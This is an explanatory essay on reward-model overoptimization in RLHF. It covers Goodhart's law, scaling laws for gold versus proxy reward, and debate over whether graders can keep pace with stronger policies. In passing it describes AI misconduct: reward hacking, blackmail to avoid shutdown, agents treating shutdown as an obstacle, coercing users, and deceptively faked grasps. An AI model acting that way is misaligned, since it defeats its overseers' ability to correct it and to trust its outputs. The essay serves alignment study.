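# Do learned reward models stay accurate when much stronger policies optimize against them?

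## The assumption and the training setup it concerns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. The reward model stands in for human judgment because no company could pay people to read every answer that a training run produces.

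*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that learned reward models could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The paper observed that users often understand their own aims only implicitly, which makes a reward hard to write down, and proposed learning the reward from users instead. In 2022 OpenAI applied this approach to its model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The approach works only if the learned reward stays accurate while a model trains against it.

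### How a policy learns from a grader

The policy is the model being trained. Formally, it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. It usually starts as a pretrained language model already fine-tuned on human-written answers.

For the comparison step, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's verdicts on chatbot answers. To a question about who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The human rater preferred the answer with Ramaphosa. A reward model has to turn thousands of such verdicts into a number $r(x,y)$ for any response at all, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

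$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either verdict, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, the difference in scores is accordingly the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. Developers fit the network's parameters $\theta$ by minimizing the logistic loss over the dataset $D$ of comparisons:

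$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if the network scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The network is normally a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so their zero point is arbitrary (OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0). The loss also covers only pairs that somebody labeled, so the scores of any other responses are extrapolations.

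There are two common ways to put the fitted score to work. In best-of-n sampling the policy draws $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, making high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

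The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's own responses, measured in nats. For example, if a commuter who used to cycle half the time and ride the bus the other half now always cycles, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats. If she had cycled only one day in a hundred before, it would be 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) selected the best of up to 60,000 samples in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which corresponds to roughly 10 nats. Both $n$ and the KL divergence are rough measures of optimization pressure, meaning how hard training or selection pushes toward a higher score.

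Human comparisons cost money, so developers have found substitutes. One is an AI grader, a language model that reads a response and judges it, often using a rubric, which is a written list of what earns points. In Constitutional AI, an early version of this training method from 2022, a model critiqued and revised its own answers using written principles, and an AI evaluator then picked the better of two responses.

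A programmed check, by contrast, is software that tests an answer, like the scanner that marks a multiple-choice exam against a key. Developers use such checks for mathematics and code. The scanner rarely misreads a mark, but it gives full credit for a lucky guess. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with language models, where a fabricated derivation earns the same reward as a sound one if only the final answer counts. Reward models and AI graders (graders, for short) carry a further risk, because a neural network produces their verdicts and can be wrong in ways that nobody specified.

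The number that the policy trains to raise is a proxy reward, whatever its source. It stands in for intended quality, which is what developers want from a response. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A call center that pays its staff per closed call will get many closed calls, including some that end before the customer has finished speaking. Gao and colleagues give a version for reward models in which longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. The reward model then scores length as quality everywhere, and the policy learns to write answers that are longer than is useful. Overoptimization occurs when raising the proxy reward further lowers intended quality. Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

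### Three forms of the assumption

A reward model is accurate enough for training if raising its score still raises intended quality on the responses the policy currently gives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the kind of responses it learned from and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses. Before training the policy, developers can measure accuracy only on the kind of responses the reward model learned from, because the optimized policy does not exist yet. Liu and colleagues therefore regard a good result on held-out comparisons as insufficient.

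The assumption that graders hold has at least three forms, each more ambitious than the one before it:

1. *Longer training.* A fixed grader holds while the same policy trains against it for longer.
2. *Stronger policy.* A fixed grader holds when a more capable policy trains against it.
3. *Keeping pace.* Graders that developers keep updating and improving hold against policies that keep improving, up to superhuman level.

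These claims are ordered by how far they extend, and a broader claim doesn't necessarily imply a narrower one. The claim that graders can keep pace with stronger policies is the most demanding, but it allows graders to be repaired, so someone can accept it and still expect every frozen grader to fail eventually. An experiment in which a frozen reward model breaks down is therefore evidence against the claim that graders stay accurate during longer training, but it leaves open whether repaired graders can keep pace.

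Success with a frozen grader doesn't generalize far either. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso relies on one such success in his November 2025 essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained lie-detection probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, then built a reward model on them and trained a language model against it. By Garriga-Alonso's account, lies fell from 25% to 5%, although nobody updated the probe during the run. This is real evidence about longer training, but it concerns one narrow property in one type of scenario and is very little evidence about superhuman policies.

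### The argument that present techniques will scale

Few people write the argument out in full. Assembled from several recent statements, it goes roughly like this:

1. Models that developers train against today's graders come out well aligned.
2. Evaluating a response is easier than producing it, so a grader can be less capable than the policy it grades.
3. When a policy exploits an error in its grader, developers notice, and they repair the grader before lasting harm follows.
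4. Each generation of models supplies better graders for the next one.
5. So graders keep pace with policies up to superhuman level, and present alignment techniques scale.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, supplies much of the evidence for the opening premise. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the models Anthropic released in May, and that Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. "Agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, fell to essentially zero after his colleagues added some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modeling. However, the main measure of alignment here is itself an AI grader. One model plays out a scenario meant to tempt the target model into misbehaving, and a separate judge model scores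 the transcript. Leike calls this metric very imperfect but the best available, and says that other tests and users' impressions agree with it. Still, if the judge and the graders used in training shared a blind spot, the scores would not reveal it.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Leike said one of his reasons for optimism was that evaluation is easier than generation. He claimed this for "a lot of tasks", including alignment research, but the argument needs a stronger claim. His team spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, and by 2026 he was reporting little progress on them.

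Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious case for the premise about repair in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They imagine agents whose reward comes from a neural network that combines signals from the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and adapts as the user reports satisfaction or distress. They argue that a badly chosen reward can then "often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". In their example, signs of human concern would change the reward of an AI built to maximize paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Leike describes a more modest loop for some areas of automated research, in which developers write a rubric, optimize against it and refine it until it is hard enough to hack.

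Garriga-Alonso expects developers to use each aligned model X to help supervise its successor, model X+1, and thinks existing tools "will probably suffice", but is not fully convinced.

Leike does not accept the conclusion. He calls the oversight of models whose actions people no longer understand an unsolved problem. He plans to build a model about as good as humans at alignment research, whose work human researchers can still read, and have it work on the rest of the problem. Under this plan, today's kind of grader has to stay accurate only for models up to roughly human level. This is a much weaker requirement than staying accurate as models get stronger, so evidence that graders meet it may be far from enough to support the full argument.

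### The opposing argument

The case against can take the same shape:

1. A grader is reliable only on responses like those it learned from.
2. Optimization moves the policy toward responses that the grader overrates.
3. The more capable the policy, the more of these responses it finds.
4. Once policies outrun human understanding, developers cannot tell that a grader is wrong, and so cannot repair it.
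5. So graders fall behind, and the techniques that depend on them do not scale.

The first two premises have solid experimental support, at least for small reward models. Gao and colleagues found that true quality first rises and then falls as the proxy reward climbs. The claim about capability is more contentious. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, and they propose a "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" to explain why. According to this hypothesis, any grader reduces an objective with many aspects to one number, so quite different behaviors receive the same score, and a strong optimizer settles on whichever of them is easiest to produce, a result they call inevitable.

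But compression explains only why graders make errors, not why those errors would grow. A larger grader that reads more of the context compresses less, so the outcome depends on whether policies or graders improve faster. Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect policies to outpace graders: when the two adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

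The empirical version of the opposing argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the failures of small, fixed reward models carry over to large, updated ones. The reward models that Gao and colleagues optimized against had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each learned from at most about 90,000 comparisons, and none got fresh labels while a policy trained against it. Current reward models can be far larger, and developers can retrain them. The premise could also be wrong in a way that supports the pessimists. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating because their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they think later systems may be able to.

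Some critics make their case without any evidence from small models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that the difficulty comes from losing ground truth. As long as a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers can fix the problem and try again. They can't rely on that with a system smarter than its overseers. Hubinger considered the models of the time well within the range that people could check, and on this view their good behavior is weak evidence about how models outside that range will behave.

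Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, answered Silver and Sutton in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025). Developers now train an agent, look at what it does, switch it off, change the reward and start over. Byrnes agrees that this works and will keep working for a while, but he argues that it will abruptly stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. He also argues that letting the reward adapt does not help if every available reward is a bad one. An agent that earns reward for steps on a fitness tracker can strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one that earns reward for the user's approval can coerce the user. He limits the argument to future agents in which reinforcement learning plays a much more central role. For language models like OpenAI's o3, which had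 a reputation for lying, he expected ordinary debugging to be enough.

Hubinger and Byrnes thus avoid the hidden premise, but their argument concerns a regime that, by Hubinger's account, nobody had yet entered. Past failures and successes are therefore only indirect evidence about it.

### Two gaps between the score and what developers want

A grader's score can be wrong for two reasons. The grader may mispredict the labelers' verdicts, which can be called the prediction gap. Or the labelers may prefer the worse response, which creates a labeling gap between their verdicts and the intended quality.

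Gao and colleagues illustrate the labeling gap with a 2017 experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. A reward model that perfectly predicted the raters' judgments would have rewarded this behavior every time. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind narrows the prediction gap but not the labeling gap.

Labels can also be too harsh. Silver and Sutton object that raters who judge a plan before seeing its consequences will mark down good strategies they don't appreciate, which limits what the agent can learn. AI graders add another possible source of error, because the labels come from a model that may not agree with human judgment. A programmed check nearly eliminates the prediction gap, but passing the check may not mean doing what the developers wanted.

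Most experiments on overoptimization measure only the prediction gap, largely because human labels are expensive. Human preferences are noisy and the effects are often small, so tracking true quality through a whole optimization run would take a huge number of labels. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. This let them measure both the proxy reward and the gold reward at any point in optimization. Because the gold model is right by definition, the labeling gap is zero, which they name as the main limitation of their work.

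If gold reward keeps rising as a policy optimizes against a grader, the grader is therefore still tracking the source of its labels. This does not show whether those labels can be trusted on work that people can barely follow, which is what worries both Hubinger and Leike. Leike compares training in that situation to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". If gold reward collapses, fresh labels from the same source may fix the problem, but they would not have helped with the robotic hand.

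## How quality rises and then falls under pressure on a fixed reward model

Human judges noticed the decline before anyone measured it with a gold model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies against one fixed reward model to summarize Reddit posts. They varied the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies optimized the reward much more heavily than others, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. Under light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries better. Under heavier optimization, their preference for the summaries fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

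With a gold model in place of the labelers, Gao and colleagues could take enough measurements to fit equations to the curve.

### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons and held back a tenth of them for testing. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They optimized it against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. They rescaled gold scores to have a variance of 1 and an average of 0 for the starting policy, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

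They plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes the divergence grows with the square of the step, so $d$ behaves roughly like a distance. Two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Quality peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gold reward of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$.

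Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n. These values are illustrative and come from no experiment.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Samples $n$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

The curve is so flat at the top that going from 150 samples to 22,000 barely changes quality. The whole gain disappears only at 25 nats, which would require drawing about 200 billion responses to every prompt. So, at least with constants like these, best-of-n wastes computing power long before it seriously reduces quality.

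Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the policy's KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ (illustrative again), gold reward peaks at about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148. The formula can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives with finite slope extrapolated worse.

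Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it held when they then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had, though sixty times as many samples raised $d$ by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning law from low divergences to high ones, but that was not an advance prediction in the same sense.

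Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a 12-million-parameter reward model picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

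The best-of-n axis also needs a small correction. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws. The bound is accurate when each response is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice, which is generally true of long answers but not of two-word answers.

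PPO diverged far more from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same change in gold reward, so a fixed divergence such as ten nats can't serve as a general safety limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, later calculated the highest reward that any policy could reach at a given divergence. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to that maximum, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. Some of PPO's divergence evidently earns no reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

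### Larger reward models, more data and a KL penalty

Larger reward models delayed the fall. With the amount of data fixed, Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ declined smoothly, and roughly linearly with the logarithm of reward model size, from 3 million parameters to 3 billion. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size and let only $\beta$ vary. Because $\beta$ sits inside an exponential, a small drop in it moves the peak a long way. In the illustrative case above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1. If the trend continued unchanged, $\beta$ would reach zero at some finite size and the fall would vanish. The experiment stopped at 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the trend flattens out first.

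Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. If that held generally, developers could use held-out loss to learn something about a reward model's robustness before training a policy.

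Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early. At any given distance, the penalized policy had a higher proxy reward but no more gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

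These results clearly contradict the claim that a fixed reward model stays accurate during longer training. Reward models stay accurate for a while, and better ones do so for longer, but in this setup quality eventually peaks and then falls if developers keep optimizing against any of them. The evidence on stronger policies is thinner, since Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

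### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The policy then serves as its own implicit reward model, in which a response's score is proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the response's probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy. Since DPO doesn't query a separate network on unfamiliar responses, one might hope that it avoids overoptimization.

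In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons, and tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. Their gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this share rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under loose constraints, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of a pass through the data, and further training made it worse.

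The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted them about equally well. It is therefore much better established that quality rises and then falls than which exact formula describes the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparison data, which many different policies can fit equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The training loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that always gives response C, which no labeler has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the space of prompts and responses, so they allow countless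 such solutions. In a toy version with a single comparison, all three methods shifted probability onto responses outside the data.

Larger models did better here. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. The smaller models' implicit rewards also tracked response length much more closely. In these methods, the same network is both the policy and the grader, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a stronger optimizer from that of a better grader.

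### How much quality a given amount of data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the dependence on data that Gao and colleagues had left without a clean law. Their model is very simple. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The higher $p$ is, the more a comparison made for one prompt helps with another. The developer has $M$ comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the policy at most $K$ nats from a base policy that also knows nothing about them. The expected gain in gold reward over the base policy, $\Delta$, then has a ceiling:

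$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The minimum comes from two separate arguments, one about divergence and one about data.

The argument about divergence starts from the base policy. Because it picks responses without regard to reward, the reward of its choice is just a draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far an average can shift when a distribution changes by $K$ nats. Here it gives, for every $t > 0$,

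$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which minimizes the right side, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Quadrupling the divergence therefore only doubles the bound on the gain, which agrees with the early, rising part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already studied square-root bounds of this kind and shown how they carry over from proxy reward to gold reward, with a term subtracted for responses that the proxy overrates.

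The argument about data relies on counting responses. $M$ comparisons mention at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even with the exact reward of every response in the dataset, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response when everything in the dataset is bad. This maximum grows very slowly with $N$. On average, the best of a thousand draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above it.

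Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the bound. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses reveals their full ranking, and choosing the highest-ranked suitable response gets within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when $K$ and $M$ are large. Random errors in the labels change the constants and the amount of data required, but not the form of the law. In practice, a developer should let the divergence budget grow with $\log(pM)$, which adds about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the data.

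They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gold reward as n increased. They also reweighted the same samples in proportion to the exponential of the proxy reward, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. They then fitted the peaks with a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$. Without label noise, this line explained 97% to 99% of the variance for every proxy size and both methods. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% to 96%.

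The law implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, about 40%. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from its value at 600 comparisons would take $600^4$, or about 130 billion. The measured gains needn't rise in exactly these proportions, because the fitted line has a free intercept. But if the law is even roughly right, collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't by itself make a fixed reward model withstand much more optimization pressure.

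There are several reasons to be cautious about the exact formula. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, plain $\log M$ fits almost as well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The square root has a statistically significant advantage only for the larger proxies trained on clean labels. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest a thousand. The curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They did not estimate $p$, so the experiments test how the peak grows with data but not how high the ceiling is.

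They also didn't train a policy. Both methods choose among responses that the starting model had already produced, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a policy to produce responses it would almost never have given before, and a reward model should be least reliable on those. The theory also doesn't cover fresh comparisons collected on the policy's current responses, because it assumes that the choice of pairs is independent of their rewards. The finding that extra data helps little therefore applies to fixed reward models, and developers who keep retraining theirs may benefit more from extra data.

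### Why limited data alone would produce a plateau

The ceiling of Aouad and colleagues flattens as $K$ grows but never falls, and their proof gives a clue to why. They consider a proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward in light of the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so more optimization never lowers gold reward on average. Gold reward rises until the policy has used up the information in the data, then levels off. A response that nobody has compared gets the average score $\mu$, so the policy gains nothing by seeking it out.

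Unlike the ideal proxy, a neural reward model extrapolates, so it can give a strange response a very high score on no evidence. A shortage of data is therefore enough to explain why quality stops rising, but quality falls only if the grader is also overconfident about unfamiliar responses. How steeply it falls depends on the distribution of the grader's errors, particularly on how common very large ones are. The decline comes from how developers currently build graders and is not inevitable for every imperfect grader. However, the ideal proxy requires a correct account of how quality varies across all possible responses, and nobody has one for language.

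Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as best-of-n selection gets stricter. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on how good the responses are at each level of the proxy's ranking, especially at the very top, where heavy selection ends up. The rise and subsequent fall keeps appearing in experiments because reward models tend to distinguish bad answers from decent ones correctly but are unreliable on the answers they score highest.

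### What a gold model leaves out

If the gold model is too easy to imitate, the experiment will make the proxies look more accurate than they are. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. The original experiment fell short of this standard, since its largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model and both used the GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues worried that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to transfer to people. The gold model in the 2026 experiments was at least 17 times the size of the proxies and came from a different model family, so the rise and fall in quality is probably not an artifact of that similarity. But the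 gold model is still a neural network, and it may make mistakes that other neural networks make and people don't.

A gold standard can also be too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained and evaluated the same kinds of policies with labels from three sources: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of their verdicts flipped at random during training. Quality rose and then fell with both the crowdworkers and the noisy pool. With the single GPT-4 prompt, quality did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which strongly contradicted the human results. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). It differed from the human annotators in its consistency, with a variance of only 0.1 on the paper's measure of disagreement, compared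 with 0.35 for the humans.

They suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails sooner. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels and their proxies still declined. But the effect of noise suggests that experiments with clean synthetic labels place the peak later than human labels would. The missing decline was at least partly real. By human judgment, the PPO policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50% of comparisons against a reference model, while the one trained on the noisy pool won 43%, no better than the model both had started from. Consistent labels from a capable judge may allow somewhat more optimization before quality falls, which matters now that AI graders supply so many labels.

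In all the gold-model experiments, the researchers found the peak by measuring the gold score at every level of pressure, so reaching the peak rewards they report requires knowing exactly when to stop. A developer training a real model has only the proxy reward, which keeps rising past the peak. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from one reward model don't apply to the next, so for a new one the developer has to do roughly what Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020 and pay people to compare outputs at several levels of pressure. This works for summaries of Reddit posts, where a labeler can read the post and tell which summary is better.

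## Why the score and the quality come apart

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and not all of them can make quality fall. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together:

- *Regressional.* A high score is partly luck, so choosing the highest scores also chooses favorable errors.
- *Extremal.* Optimization reaches responses unlike the ones on which score and quality went together, and there the relationship breaks down.
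- *Causal.* The score rewards something that usually accompanies quality without producing it, and the policy supplies that thing alone.
- *Adversarial.* An agent with its own aims, or with an incentive to raise the score, works on the measure.

### Luck in the score

Write a grader's score as $S = X + Z$, where $X$ is the quality of a response and $Z$ is the grader's error. Suppose that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, both with an average of zero. Among responses that score $c$, the probability density of quality $x$ is then proportional to

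$$\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(c-x)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\right)$$

This is again a normal distribution, so its average is at its peak, where $x/\mathrm{Var}(X) = (c-x)/\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=c] = c\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the average share of a response's above-average score that comes from quality rather than error. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.5, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. A response that scores 3 points above average is then 2.4 points better in quality on average, and the other 0.6 points are error. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the fraction drops to 20%, and the same response is on average only 0.6 points better.

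The share stays above zero however bad the grader is, so a higher score still means higher quality on average. Regressional error therefore makes optimization less productive but can't by itself make quality fall. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it also holds approximately when the error isn't normally distributed but always lies within a narrow range.

Choosing the response with the highest score favors responses whose scores are too high by chance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to counter, using Bayes' rule. For example, a basketball team that drafts players on height alone can estimate how much skill to expect at each height. But if every score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks all scores by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. It can change which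 response ranks first only when there is a way to estimate which scores are less reliable.

### Leaving the range where the score was right

Extremal error can reverse the gains. Suppose that an answer of $L$ hundred words has quality $L - L^2/10$, and that the labeled answers have at most 200 words. On those answers, the straight line $0.8L$ is never off by more than 0.1, so a reward model that learned it would look excellent. But true quality peaks at 500 words and is back to zero at 1,000, where the line gives a score of 8. (The numbers are invented.)

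Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where the relationship stays the same but the data covered too little of it. In their other extremal case, the relationship changes at some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register. Gao and colleagues expect extremal error to be the main reason gold reward fell in their experiments. On this view, $\beta$ declines in larger reward models because they extrapolate better.

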